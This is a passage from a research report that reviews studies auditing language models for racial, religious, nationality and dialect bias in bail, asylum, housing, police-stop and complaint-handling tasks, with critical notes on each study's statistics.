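Random changes also inflate these averages of absolute values. A model that is sure of its answer rarely changes it for any reason, so the low figure for violent calls doesn't measure this noise. The ambiguous calls needed their own check, such as a pair with two equally irrelevant descriptions. A few large shifts also strongly affect the averages. The monument call alone accounts for about 85% of Claude's total shift on religion. Leaving out the three largest shifts, two from Claude and one from DeepSeek, reduces the religion average from 0.193 to 0.150, which is still above the figures for gender and race.

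The significance tests also treat the 30 runs of each version as independent, although the audit has closer to ten distinct observations per version. The runs use ten pairs of opening and closing phrases, such as "Hi, can you hear me?" and "Okay, that is all", three times each, and at temperature zero the three runs of the same text should usually give the same answer.

A more cautious test counts each model once. In the English version of the abandoned bag story, nine models moved up, one moved down and one didn't change. If models that changed were equally likely to move up or down, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. That is reasonable evidence, though much weaker than the reported p-value of below 0.001 suggests. The test also covers only one bag story, and a different story might produce a different shift.

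The average shift was larger in English than in Mandarin, both for race (0.109 versus 0.055) and for religion (0.210 versus 0.176). This difference can't be attributed to language alone, because the interpreter who translated the calls also changed their setting to Chinese streets and institutions.

### Religion is a small part of the research

The best-known early work on religion tested associations rather than decisions. In 2021, Abid, Farooqi and Zou had GPT-3 continue a sentence that began with two Muslims walking into somewhere. About 66% of the continuations were violent, as Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) recount in *MIRAGE*, and in another test the model compared Muslims to terrorists 23% of the time. GPT-3 is now an old model, but the abandoned-bag result suggests that a similar association may still influence newer ones. The monument result shows that the effect on decisions doesn't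 always go in the expected direction.

*When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) describes research on religious bias as scant, and *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) notes that few papers examine religion in depth. Much of this research concerns stereotypes, moral questions or religious advice. Research on caste has similar limits. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) uses stories written by models, not case files. *FairI Tales* (2025) used a judgement task and found bias against Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste system, but mixed results for religions.

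Among studies of legal decisions, *LLMs on Trial* includes Muslim, Christian and Buddhist defendants, but its results for them are weak and inconsistent. None of these studies gives a usable estimate of how a model would treat a Jewish or Sikh person in a police, bail or asylum case.

### Hindu and Muslim names in Indian bail cases

One study of bail decisions found a large religious gap, but it tested a decision tree rather than a language model. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of simple tests, such as whether a certain word is present. In *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?*, Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues (2023) trained one on a sample of 10,000 Hindi-language cases from Uttar Pradesh. Courts had granted bail in 36% of them. The researchers reduced each case to seven features (five keywords and two types of crime). They then swapped Hindu and Muslim names among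 the keywords and compared the predicted probability that the court would deny bail.

The overall gap was 0.237, or nearly 24 percentage points. It was 0.48 for theft and 0.38 for dowry cases, but only 0.071 for murder and 0.054 for drug cases. Girhepuje and colleagues call this a failure of demographic parity, which usually means a difference in outcomes between real groups. They changed only the names, so the gap they measured is closer to a counterfactual gap.

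The direction of the bias is less clear. In nine of 11 murder cases where the tree had predicted a denial, Hindu names changed the prediction to bail more often than Muslim names did. In three dowry cases where the tree had predicted bail, Hindu names changed the prediction to a denial more often. Girhepuje and colleagues interpret this as bias against Muslims in murder cases and against Hindus in dowry cases. But Hindu names caused more changes in both sets, and the paper gives the number of changes rather than the share of names that caused one. The pattern could therefore arise because the researchers tried more Hindu names.

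A name also has far more influence when it is one of seven features than when it appears in a full case file. The researchers tested only cases whose keywords included a Hindu or Muslim name, which wasn't necessarily the defendant's. The result shows that a model trained on court records can learn to treat names differently, but not how large the gap would be in a language model, whether general-purpose or fine-tuned on Indian law. Girhepuje and colleagues also warn that the result is not evidence of bias among Indian judges. Most people in Uttar Pradesh are Hindu, so the tree had more Hindu cases to learn from.

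### Choosing between immigrants

In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) tested language models on nationality rather than religion. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a US immigration officer and choose the better of two applicants, using 10,000 randomly generated pairs. The profiles varied in nine ways, including education, profession, English and country of origin. The design copied a 2015 experiment by Hainmueller and Hopkins with human participants, so Mao and Zhao could compare the models' choices with people's.

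The table shows their coefficients as changes in the odds of being chosen, compared with an otherwise identical applicant from India. An asterisk marks significance at the 5% level.

| Country of origin | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | −47%* | −9% | +43%* |
| Sudan | −27%* | −7% | +36%* |
| Somalia | −24%* | −16% | +14% |
| Germany | +22%* | +58%* | +32%* |
| Mexico | +3% | −10% | −22%* |

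People were less likely to choose applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia, while GPT-4 favoured those from Iraq and Sudan. Five of the nine countries made a significant difference to GPT-4's choices, although Mao and Zhao say that most countries made no significant difference to the models. Their statement is true of GPT-3.5. All these effects were much smaller than that of a job offer. A contract with an American employer multiplied GPT-4's odds of choosing an applicant by about 80, compared with plans to look for work after arriving.

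Mao and Zhao also interviewed the models, and the answers were quite different from the models' choices. GPT-4 wrote that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need extra security checks, but it had not penalised applicants from those countries when choosing between applicants. Its answers also suggested a preference for Germans over Poles, while its choices slightly favoured Poles. An agency that asked a model to describe its own biases could therefore get a misleading answer. Both models are old, so these preferences may not apply to current ones.

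The experiment provides little evidence about religion. Iraq, Sudan and Somalia have mostly Muslim populations, but a model may also associate them with war or poverty. The profiles mention religion only in one possible reason for applying, to escape "political/religious persecution", and don't give the applicant's faith. Choosing between two immigrants also differs from deciding an asylum claim, which depends on the danger to the applicant, not on a job offer.

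### Asylum claims and their summaries

A cue about race or religion could easily affect an asylum decision, because officials often have little evidence beyond the applicant's own account. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) reviews research that found large differences in grant rates between and within US immigration courts. Applicants' chances varied with the judge's gender and previous work, for example. An article on the legal debate site Verfassungsblog adds that assumptions about an applicant's religion affect whether officials believe them.

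A Danish study suggests that language models also have the most trouble with less certain cases. In *LLMs as annotators of credibility assessment in Danish asylum decisions*, Humblot-Renaux, Jahromi and colleagues (2026) had models read decisions by Denmark's Refugee Appeals Board and label whether the board had assessed the applicant's credibility and, if so, whether it had believed the applicant. They selected the best performers from 21 models and tested 15 combinations of model and prompt on 200 decisions.

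All 15 combinations labelled the same 144 decisions correctly. For every decision that fewer than three quarters of the combinations labelled correctly, at least one of the two human experts had also reported medium or low confidence. The majority answer was wrong in eight cases, and one of the experts later judged four of those answers acceptable. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured accuracy but not differences by religion or nationality, and eight errors would be too few to compare many groups. The models labelled decisions that the board had already made rather than deciding claims. The cases on which the models disagreed are a sensible place to look for any effect of identity cues on such labels.

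The question applies more directly to Britain's asylum tools. Besides the interview summariser, the Home Office has tested a tool that finds and summarises information about applicants' countries. According to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), both use GPT-4o and write new text rather than only retrieving passages. Specialists removed 9% of the interview summaries from the pilot, and these may have come more often from some groups than others. Open Rights Group raises this question about nationality and language in *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026). Norris gives 334 logged cases in the group that used the tool, which suggests that specialists removed only about 30 summaries, probably too few to show whether groups differed.

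Mohammad and Sheikh have designed a matched-pair test of this kind of tool. A model receives an invented asylum file and is asked for a neutral summary of at most 100 words, including anything that bears on the applicant's credibility. The applicant lost a job and was harassed after a public dispute with a local official. The file includes a termination letter and two affidavits but no report of physical violence, so an official deciding the case could reasonably see the claim as strong or weak. One version gives the applicant a name associated with Muslims, and the others use names associated with Christians, Jews, Hindus or secular people.

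The paper's results are not yet reliable, because the caption of its main results table describes the numbers as illustrative placeholders, and the abstract and the text give different sizes for the same effects. The design also needs some changes. One passage gives country of origin as an example of the identity cue in the asylum task, but the sample file changes the name and keeps the country neutral. Only the name is a suitable cue, since a different country could change the merits of the claim.

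The proposed measure also doesn't fit this task, because it takes the absolute difference between two decision scores from 0 to 1 and the task produces a paragraph. Auditors could instead ask asylum caseworkers to rate the claim from each summary with the name removed, or count how often each version leaves out the termination letter or the affidavits. They would also need several summaries of the same file under the same name to measure how much the output varies by chance, because Mohammad and Sheikh specify a temperature of 0.7, which makes the model's output vary between runs.

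## Are errors on real case files shared equally between groups?

A model that ignores names can still be wrong more often about one group, because the rest of the file may predict the correct decision less well for that group. Suppose a model judges benefit claims partly by how many supporting documents the file contains, and recent immigrants' files contain fewer because many of their documents are in another language and haven't been translated. Swapping the names wouldn't change the model's decisions, but it would reject a larger share of valid claims from immigrants than from other applicants. A fine-tuned model may also do worse on a small group because it had fewer examples of that group to learn from.

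An auditor needs real files to detect this, since invented ones won't contain these differences. The auditor also needs a reliable correct answer for each file and a record of each person's race or religion. Few studies have all three. The two audits of real files below cover race but not religion.

### Predicting where homeless clients will be housed

*Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026) used records from a nonprofit whose outreach workers visit people living on the streets. The data cover 471 clients whom the workers saw at least once a month from 2019 to 2021. The models had to predict the best placement each client reached by 2021: still on the streets (0), another temporary place such as a hospital (1), a shelter or transitional housing (2), or permanent supportive housing (3).

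The researchers turned each client's record into a short text that included race, gender, age range, any refusal of services and the best placement before 2019. In some tests they added a language model's summary of the outreach workers' earlier notes. They compared two Llama models, with 17 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), with a random forest, a conventional method that combines many decision trees.

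Their main fairness measure uses the true-positive rate. Of the clients who really reached a given placement, this is the share for whom the model predicted it. They compared each group's rate with the rate for all clients and ignored the direction of the difference:

mean gap for group g = average over placements of | rate for group g − rate for everyone |

The groups were men and women, and White, Black and other clients. The paper doesn't explain how it combines them into the single figures below.

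| Model | Accuracy | Mean gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17B, zero-shot | 33.1% | 0.028 | 0.088 |
| 17B, zero-shot, told the strongest predictor | 61.5% | 0.042 | 0.141 |
| 70B, zero-shot | 23.2% | 0.012 | 0.112 |
| 70B, zero-shot, with note summaries | 30.8% | 0.039 | 0.109 |
| 70B, fine-tuned | 70.2% | 0.071 | 0.209 |
| 70B, fine-tuned, with note summaries | 68.6% | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| 70B, fine-tuned, with note summaries and strongest predictor | 68.6% | 0.060 | 0.470 |
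| Random forest | 61.2% | 0.071 | 0.174 |

Fine-tuning the 70B model tripled its accuracy and multiplied the mean gap by about six. Lee and colleagues call this a trade-off between performance and fairness, but the zero-shot model is a poor standard of fairness. Its accuracy was slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing, and the zero-shot models tended to predict placement 2. A model that predicted 2 for everyone would have a true-positive rate of 100% for that placement and zero for the others in every group, so its gap would be zero even though its predictions would be useless. The random forest is a better comparison. It had the same mean gap as the fine-tuned model but was less accurate.

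The gap of 0.071 also reflects gender more than race. Women had lower true-positive rates than men in most of the models, especially after fine-tuning. Differences by race were smaller, and the paper shows them only in charts. Lee and colleagues attribute the gender gap to the data, which contain about four men for every woman. That is plausible, but adding artificial records of women until there were about 70% as many women as men did not consistently help in their tests. Leaving race and gender out of the prompt did not consistently help either.

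Telling a model which fact best predicted the outcome, the client's best placement before 2019, had mixed effects. The hint nearly doubled the 17B model's accuracy but raised its mean gap from 0.028 to 0.042. Lee and colleagues suggest that past placements reflect unequal access to housing, so a model that relies on them may repeat the inequality. In the fine-tuned model with summaries, the hint left accuracy unchanged and raised the largest gap from 0.097 to 0.470. Lee and colleagues suggest that it upset a balance the model had learned in training, but they did not test this.

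The measure also makes differences look smaller than they are. Suppose there are four times as many men as women, and the true-positive rate is 70% for men and 50% for women. The rate for everyone is 66%, which is closer to the men's rate because there are more men. It is 4 points from the men's rate and 16 from the women's, and the average of those distances is 10 points, half the real difference.

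### How little 71 people can show

Lee and colleagues set aside 15% of the clients for testing, or about 71 people. With four men for every woman, about 14 would be women. If the model is right about 10 of them, or 71%, the uncertainty is roughly:

standard error = √(0.71 × 0.29 / 14) = 0.12

95% interval = 71% ± 24 points = about 48% to 95%

The true-positive rates are even less certain, because each is calculated from only the women in one placement. If the 14 women were spread evenly over the four placements, there would be three or four in each. A model that was right about three of four women would have a rate of 75%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 19% to 99%. One more mistake would lower the rate to 50%.

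Even a model with the same 70% chance of being right about each person would show gaps between groups this small. Its rate of correct answers for four women would differ from 70% by 19 points on average. The mean gaps in the table are smaller than this partly because they include larger groups, whose rates vary less. The largest gap, 0.470, could come from a single person, because a group with one member in a placement has a rate of either 0% or 100%.

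The published accuracies don't match whole numbers of people out of 71, since 49 correct answers would be 69.0% and 50 would be 70.4%. The test set may have been a different size, or the figures may average several runs. Either way, the improvement in accuracy from fine-tuning is far too large to be chance. The mean gap fell from 0.071 to 0.021 when the researchers added note summaries, but this result is much less certain, and they give no intervals for it.

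Cross-validation would have used the data better. It repeats the training several times and sets aside different clients for testing each time, so every client is tested once. That would have given predictions for about 94 women and narrowed the interval for their overall accuracy to about 9 points either side.

Housing placements, like arrest records, can reflect discrimination, and more data would not fix that. If a landlord turned away a Black client because of race, a model that predicted the failed placement would count as accurate.

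### Judging whether police stops were lawful

*Prose and Cons*, by Abrams and Choi, uses a much larger dataset from an unnamed major American city. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Terry v. Ohio*, police may stop someone only if they can point to specific facts that make them suspect a crime. Officers in the city write a short account of their reasons for each stop. After a lawsuit over these stops, lawyers for the plaintiffs read a random sample of the accounts and decided whether each one justified the stop. Abrams and Choi used 41,332 of these decisions from 2012 to 2023 to fine-tune and test models.

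| Who or what judged the stops | Agreement with the plaintiffs' lawyers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 90.1% |
| Llama 3.2, fine-tuned | 87.9% |
| The city's own lawyer (1,311 stops) | 87.0% |
| Random forest | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.2, zero-shot with detailed instructions | 81.5% |
| Law student, trained for the task | 77.0% |

The plaintiffs' lawyers found 80.3% of the stops justified, so a program that always answered "lawful" would be right 80.3% of the time. GPT-5.2 did barely better than that, while the best model was right 90.1% of the time. Abrams and Choi also report the best model's F1 score, which reflects both the lawful stops it rejected and the unlawful ones it approved. If the test set had the usual share of lawful stops, the accuracy and F1 score together imply that the model approved roughly three in ten unlawful stops but rejected only about one in twenty lawful ones.

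Abrams and Choi don't report either kind of error by race. They write in a footnote that they tested whether the model's errors on the test set were related to the suspect's race, ethnicity or sex, and found only small and statistically insignificant relationships, but they give no figures.

That check matters because they then use the model to estimate the legality of about a million stops. They find that stops of Black suspects were 1.0 percentage point more likely to be unlawful than stops of White suspects, after allowing for time, place and officer. Among non-Hispanic men, the difference was 1.6 points. If the model applied a more lenient standard to stops of one group, its errors could create or hide a difference of that size.

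The test set is probably too small to rule this out. It contains about 4,100 stops, of which about 2,900 would involve Black suspects and 1,160 White ones. If the model is wrong about 10% of the stops in each group:

standard error of the difference = √(0.1 × 0.9 × (1/2,900 + 1/1,160)) = 0.010

The 95% interval would extend about 2 points in each direction, more than the differences Abrams and Choi report. Their test also keeps the sign of each error, so opposite errors cancel out. It could therefore miss a model that was less accurate for Black men if the model wrongly approved as many stops of Black men as it wrongly rejected.

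The answers treated as correct also have limits, because the lawyers who supplied them worked for one side of the lawsuit and read the full accounts, including any descriptions of race. Their agreement with the city's lawyer ranged from 65.4% in the stops where the fine-tuned model's confidence was lowest to 95.6% where it was highest. An auditor could calculate the error rates for each race twice, once with each side's answers, to see whether a disparity depends on which side supplied the answers.

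Neither the lawyers nor the model could correct for bias in the officers' written accounts. If an officer describes a Black man's behaviour as more suspicious than the same behaviour by a White man, the lawyers may accept both stops, and a model that agrees with them will seem accurate. Abrams and Choi acknowledge this problem and argue that it would make their estimate of the racial difference in unlawful stops too low. An auditor could check the accounts against body-camera footage in a sample of cases.

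### When the files don't record race

If an agency hasn't recorded race, an auditor can try to infer it from names. The standard American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines how common a surname is in each racial group with the racial make-up of the person's neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the person belongs to each group. Many researchers then label each person with the most likely group, which is called assigning a hard label.

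When an auditor labels some people with the wrong race or religion, the difference in error rates between groups usually looks smaller than it is. Suppose a model is wrong about 20% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants. Of the people the auditor labels Black, 80% are Black and the rest are white, and of those labeled white, 90% are white and the rest are Black. If the model is wrong equally often about mislabeled and correctly labeled people of the same race, the auditor would measure error rates of 18% and 11%, a gap of 7 percentage points instead of 10.

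measured error rate, labelled Black = 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%

measured error rate, labelled white = 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11%

The auditor finds a gap of 7 points instead of 10.

Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, measured the size of this effect using the real names of 19,998 voters from North Carolina, where the voter file records self-reported race. In this sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of White voters had registered as Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. The researchers then estimated the gap again, using race inferred from names. Hard labels from every tool they tested understated the gap by 36% to 65%, so an auditor would have found a gap of only 19 to 34 points. With surnames alone, one common tool labelled 82% of Black voters as White.

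Weighting each person by their probability of belonging to each group, instead of assigning them to a single group, made the estimates worse. The weighted estimates understated the gap by 58% to 81%. A person with a 60% chance of being Black counts 60% towards the Black average and 40% towards the others, so every average includes people from other groups, which brings the averages closer together.

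A method called BIRDiE came within 3 points of the true gap. It estimates race and the outcome together, so the outcome, here party registration, helps to indicate a person's race. It assumes that, among people of the same race in the same area, the outcome is unrelated to the name. That is reasonable for party registration but doubtful for the errors of a model that reads names, which might make more mistakes about Black people called Washington than about Black people called Miller. BIRDiE is therefore better suited to audits in which the agency removes names before the model reads the files.

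Language models can also guess race from names, but they may refuse. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only about half of the voters who reported one of the four main racial groups. Of those labels, 89.3% were correct, the highest accuracy of any tool, partly because the names it labelled were easier. It answered "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters, so its labels made White voters seem about 10 years older than Black voters on average, when the true difference was 4.3 years.

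Dasanaike (2026) is more optimistic in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*. The best language models correctly identified the race of up to 83.8% of American voters, compared with 78.0% for a version of BISG that also uses first names. They also showed less of a known bias in BISG, which too often labels Black voters in wealthy neighbourhoods as White. The same approach can infer religious sect in Lebanon and caste in India, where BISG lacks the tables it needs.

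Inferring people's religion could help auditors measure error gaps between religious groups, which the two case-file audits don't cover. But Pipal and colleagues found that a tool can label most people correctly and still give a badly wrong estimate of the gap between groups. An auditor who relies on inferred religion should first ask a sample of the people concerned what their religion is, then check that the inferred labels give the same error gap as their answers.

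### What summaries leave out

Researchers can audit summaries by having a model summarise both versions of a matched pair, then comparing which facts each summary includes and how it describes them. The most detailed example comes from social care, but it tests only gender.

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used notes on older people receiving care from a London council. Rickman had Llama 3 rewrite each note with the person's gender swapped, then kept 617 pairs whose sentences matched in number and length. He excluded notes about domestic violence or mastectomies because changing the gender could change the situation.

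Rickman compared the summaries by rating their tone with software, counting words about topics such as physical health, and testing which individual words appeared more often for one gender. Before rating the summaries, he ran the software on the original pairs of notes, which differed only in gender, and discarded one tool because it rated the two versions differently. An audit for racial bias needs the same check, since the measuring tool may itself be biased.

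Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender differences in topics or words, but Google Gemma's did. Gemma used words about physical health 15,065 times for men and 14,391 times for women, a difference of about 5%. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. In one pair of summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications". A care manager who read both might think the man needed more help.

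A model can produce such differences by leaving out a fact for one person or inventing one for the other. Rickman searched the notes and summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented diagnoses across all the models, so Gemma was mostly omitting women's conditions. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023), which tested news articles, found instead that gender bias often involved invented details, so an auditor has to check for both omissions and inventions.

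Counting words can miss a rare but serious difference. An older model, BART, used the word "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men, a difference that was not statistically significant. But Rickman points out that one sentence about a woman's unwise decisions could affect her care if the summary for an otherwise identical man leaves it out.

Rickman recommends testing ethnicity as well as gender. Llama 3's good result on gender does not show that it would summarise Black and white clients' notes alike, because a model may respond differently to race and gender. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) found meaningful differences between summaries of résumés up to 20% of the time when comparing racial groups, but only 3% of the time when comparing genders.

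*All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others* (Kim, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of race in an administrative task. American agencies have to consider public comments on the rules they propose, and some use AI to process them. The researchers added a name and an occupation to each of 182 comments, using 16 names associated with White, Black, Hispanic or Asian people and two occupations, financial analyst and street vendor. Eight models summarised every version, as well as the original comment. The researchers then used software to compare the summaries' tone, length and reading level, and how much of the comment's meaning they preserved.

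Race had small effects on the tone and length of the summaries, but these effects varied by name and disappeared with two other prompts. For example, the name Darnell Washington changed the summaries more than Tamika Jefferson did. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models were probably responding to individual names rather than to race, but note that two names for each combination of race and gender are too few to rule out a broader pattern.

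Occupation had a more consistent effect. All eight models preserved less of a comment's meaning when it came from a street vendor, by about 1% on average, and their summaries used language about 0.7 school grades simpler. Individual summaries can lose much more than the average. One model summarised a comment in detail when no author was given, but when the author was a street vendor it wrote, "No further substantive feedback was provided." No human readers rated the summaries, so it's unclear how often the models dropped an argument that an official would have wanted to read.

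The evidence on other kinds of summary is weaker. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) found that summaries of life-story interviews emphasised work for Black women and leisure for white women, but it compared different people's stories rather than matched pairs. *Questioning Biases in Case Judgment Summaries* (2023) found no strong evidence of racial bias in summaries of Indian and British court judgments. But it counted words associated with Black and white people, and the Indian judgments contained none of the words listed for Black people. Counting words also can't detect whether a summary leaves out a Black defendant's strongest argument.

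There are still no usable results on race or religion for summaries of asylum interviews. An auditor could start by asking caseworkers to list the facts in each transcript that matter to the claim, such as a beating, an arrest or a medical report. After a model has summarised both versions of each matched pair, reviewers who can't see the names would mark which facts are missing. The counterfactual gap is the share of facts missing with one cue minus the share missing with the other. Reviewers should also mark invented facts and separately record omissions that could change the decision, because leaving out an arrest matters more than leaving out a date.

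## Does the way a person writes change the labels a model gives?

People write complaints, witness statements and messages to caseworkers in their own words, so a text can signal the writer's race even after an agency has removed the name. Models label the same message differently when it is written in African American English, and the differences are much larger than those from swapping names. The largest differences are in labels for tone, which may simply reflect social convention. But convention doesn't explain why models also tend to rate the writer as less intelligent, or why older models were more likely to convict the writer of a crime.

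### One complaint in two dialects

Here is an invented complaint to a housing office in Standard American English:

> The apartment is cold. My landlord is always saying he is going to fix the heat, but he hasn't done anything.

Here is the same complaint in African American English:

> The apartment cold. My landlord be sayin he gon fix the heat, but he ain't done nothin.

| Feature | Example | What it does |
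|---|---|---|
| No "is" or "are" | "The apartment cold" | Speakers can usually omit the verb where Standard English could shorten it ("the apartment's cold") |
| Habitual "be" | "be sayin" | Shows that something happens repeatedly |
| "Gon" | "he gon fix" | Marks the future |
| "Ain't" | "he ain't done" | Makes the verb negative, here in place of "hasn't" |
| Negative concord | "ain't done nothin" | Uses two negative words for one negation, as Spanish does |
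| Final "-in" | "sayin" | Spells "-ing" as many people pronounce it |

These are rules of grammar and pronunciation, and some of them affect meaning. A caseworker who read "be sayin" as "is saying" would miss that the landlord has made the same promise many times. Many white Americans also say "ain't" and "sayin", so those two features are weaker signals of race than habitual "be".

### Judging people by their tweets

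In the 1960s, linguists studied prejudice about speech by playing recordings in two languages or dialects and asking listeners what the speakers were like. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted this method, known as matched guise, for language models. The study used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English, and a separate sample of unpaired tweets in both dialects.

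They put each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded how probable the model considered various next words. For the translated pairs, they calculated:

association = (1/n) × Σ log [ P(word | African American English tweet i) / P(word | Standard tweet i) ]

A positive value means that the model links the word more strongly with African American English. This is a counterfactual gap in log-probabilities.

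The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The words that the models linked most strongly with African American English included "dirty", "lazy" and "rude". On average, these associations were more negative than the stereotypes about Black people that Americans reported in any of four surveys between 1933 and 2012. Each of eight features of the dialect evoked stereotypes when tested separately, and texts with more of these features evoked stronger stereotypes.

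In another test, the models acted as judges in imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. They convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used Standard American English. Hofmann and colleagues wanted only to see whether dialect affected these decisions, and they don't support using models to make them.

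These percentages combine the translated pairs with the unpaired tweets, which may differ in topic as well as dialect, so dialect may not account for the whole gap. The researchers report that the two sets gave consistent results overall. The tweets had nothing to do with any crime, so, as with the ambiguous police calls, the gap would probably be smaller if the models had more facts.

The study's most influential finding concerns training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. GPT-3 had no such training, while its successor GPT-3.5 did. When prompts mentioned Black people explicitly, the average favourability of the models' top five adjectives rose from −0.22 to 1.05, on a scale from −2 to 2. When the prompts contained only dialect, it barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. (The journal version omits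 the minus sign before 0.22. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), includes it, and only the negative figure fits the published test statistic.)

Hofmann and colleagues write that human feedback exacerbates the discrepancy between open and hidden prejudice. The discrepancy grew only because open prejudice shrank, while hidden prejudice didn't change significantly for the worse. The comparison also involves just two models, which differ in more than their use of human feedback.

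### Small effects of names, large effects of dialect

Törnberg tested both kinds of cue, names and dialect, on 19 models from nine organisations in early 2026. The names experiment added names to 211 bland introductions containing lines like "Routine suits me fine". The models applied 39 yes-or-no labels to them, giving about 4 million answers. In the dialect experiment, the models applied 16 labels to 15 introductions and 20 confrontational or frustrated messages, each written in both dialects, giving about 144,000 answers.

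The table shows the average gap in the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points. The number of models with a significant gap is in brackets.

| Label | Black name, compared with white name | African American English, compared with Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.9 (1 of 19) | −77.4 (19 of 19) |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 (1 of 19) | −68.8 (19 of 19) |
| Hireable | +3.1 (0 of 19) | −30.5 (14 of 19) |
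| Self-disciplined | −6.0 (7 of 19) | −14.8 (9 of 19) |

Most name effects were tiny. Black names raised "aggressive" by 1.2 points on average, and the effect was significant in only one model, although it was in the same direction in 18 of the 19. Of the 2,964 combinations of model, label and minority group, 116 were significant after correction for multiple tests. In the dialect experiment, 121 of 304 combinations were significant. African American English also lowered "intelligent" by 17.9 points and "credible message" by 14.2, and raised "angry" by 15.3 and "toxic" by 9.1.

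Llama 4 Maverick had the most extreme results. It labeled 94% of the Standard introductions as professional in tone, but none of those in African American English. It applied the label "prison" to none of the Standard introductions and 22% of the African American English ones. For "drug user", the figures were 0.4% and 27%.

The table's two columns aren't directly comparable, because a name is one word, while Törnberg used up to nine dialect features throughout a text. People vary in how many of these features they use, and many use fewer when writing to an official, so the gap may be smaller for real complaints.

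The small number of texts is another limit. Törnberg averaged the repeated answers for each text before testing the gaps, and a 77-point gap is convincing even with 15 pairs. But one researcher's set of introductions can't represent everything people write to a housing office or the police, and the smaller gaps could change with different texts.

The models also received ten texts at a time, drawn at random from both dialects. Most batches would have contained both versions of at least one text, which could have led the models to compare them. An agency that sends a model one complaint at a time might get smaller gaps between dialects.

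Three Gemini models gave usable answers only 75% to 80% of the time in the dialect experiment, which Törnberg attributes to refusals on negative labels. A model that always refused four of the 16 labels would have a rate of 75%. Törnberg found no sign that refusals depended on dialect. They are unlikely to have affected labels such as "professional tone", but the averages for labels such as "prison" are less reliable.

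### Why did minority names make people more hireable?

All 19 models were more likely to label a person hireable if the person had a Black name rather than a white one, the opposite of what Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers. The gap averaged 3.1 points for Black names and wasn't significant in any single model. For Arab names, it averaged 7.6 points and was significant in 12 models.

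Törnberg interprets this as overcorrection. Name-based discrimination in hiring is the best-known test of racial bias, so developers may have trained their models too strongly against it. They may have paid less attention to dialect, which would explain why the same models called people less hireable when they wrote in African American English. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, one of Hofmann's co-authors, makes a similar argument in Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*, saying that developers fix only the problems critics have pointed out.

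The explanation is plausible, but Törnberg did not test it. That would require comparing versions of the same model before and after the relevant training, and the study used only finished models. It also isn't clear why developers would have overcorrected for Arab names but not for Hispanic ones, which had an average hireability gap of −0.1 points. Arab names also made models more likely to call people intelligent and ambitious, which could have raised their hireability without any special correction. That can't explain the result for Black names, which made most models less likely to call people ambitious.

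An auditor who tested only names and hireability would conclude that these models slightly favour Black applicants, but would find a 30-point gap in the other direction by changing the dialect.

### What other recent studies add

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini on Hofmann's 2,019 translated pairs of tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The researchers measured the gaps with Cohen's d, the average difference between the two versions' ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The models rated the Standard tweets as more articulate, with a medium effect (d of about 0.6 to 0.7). The effect for determination was negligible (d below 0.2).

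When the models rated both versions in the same prompt, most gaps grew, with DeepSeek's rising by 52% on average. This could affect offices that want a model to rank complaints by urgency, because ranking usually means showing the model several complaints at once.

Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. They conclude that explicit labels often amplify bias, contrary to Hofmann and colleagues. Their results are more mixed, since the labels reduced the gaps for Llama and DeepSeek when the models rated tweets separately. The two findings could both be right, because Hofmann and colleagues' labels named a race and Kondapally and colleagues' named a dialect. Developers may have trained models to speak well of Black people without teaching them anything about the phrase "African American Vernacular English".

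*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller version of Hofmann's experiment, run on Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini. It used 15 pairs of sentences, with one sentence in Standard English and the other in African American English. Claude chose "lazy" for three of the Standard sentences and ten of the African American English ones. When asked whether the writer was a software engineer or a janitor, it chose engineer for seven Standard sentences and one African American English sentence. But when asked whether the writer was likely to get into trouble, all three models nearly always answered "unlikely" for both dialects.

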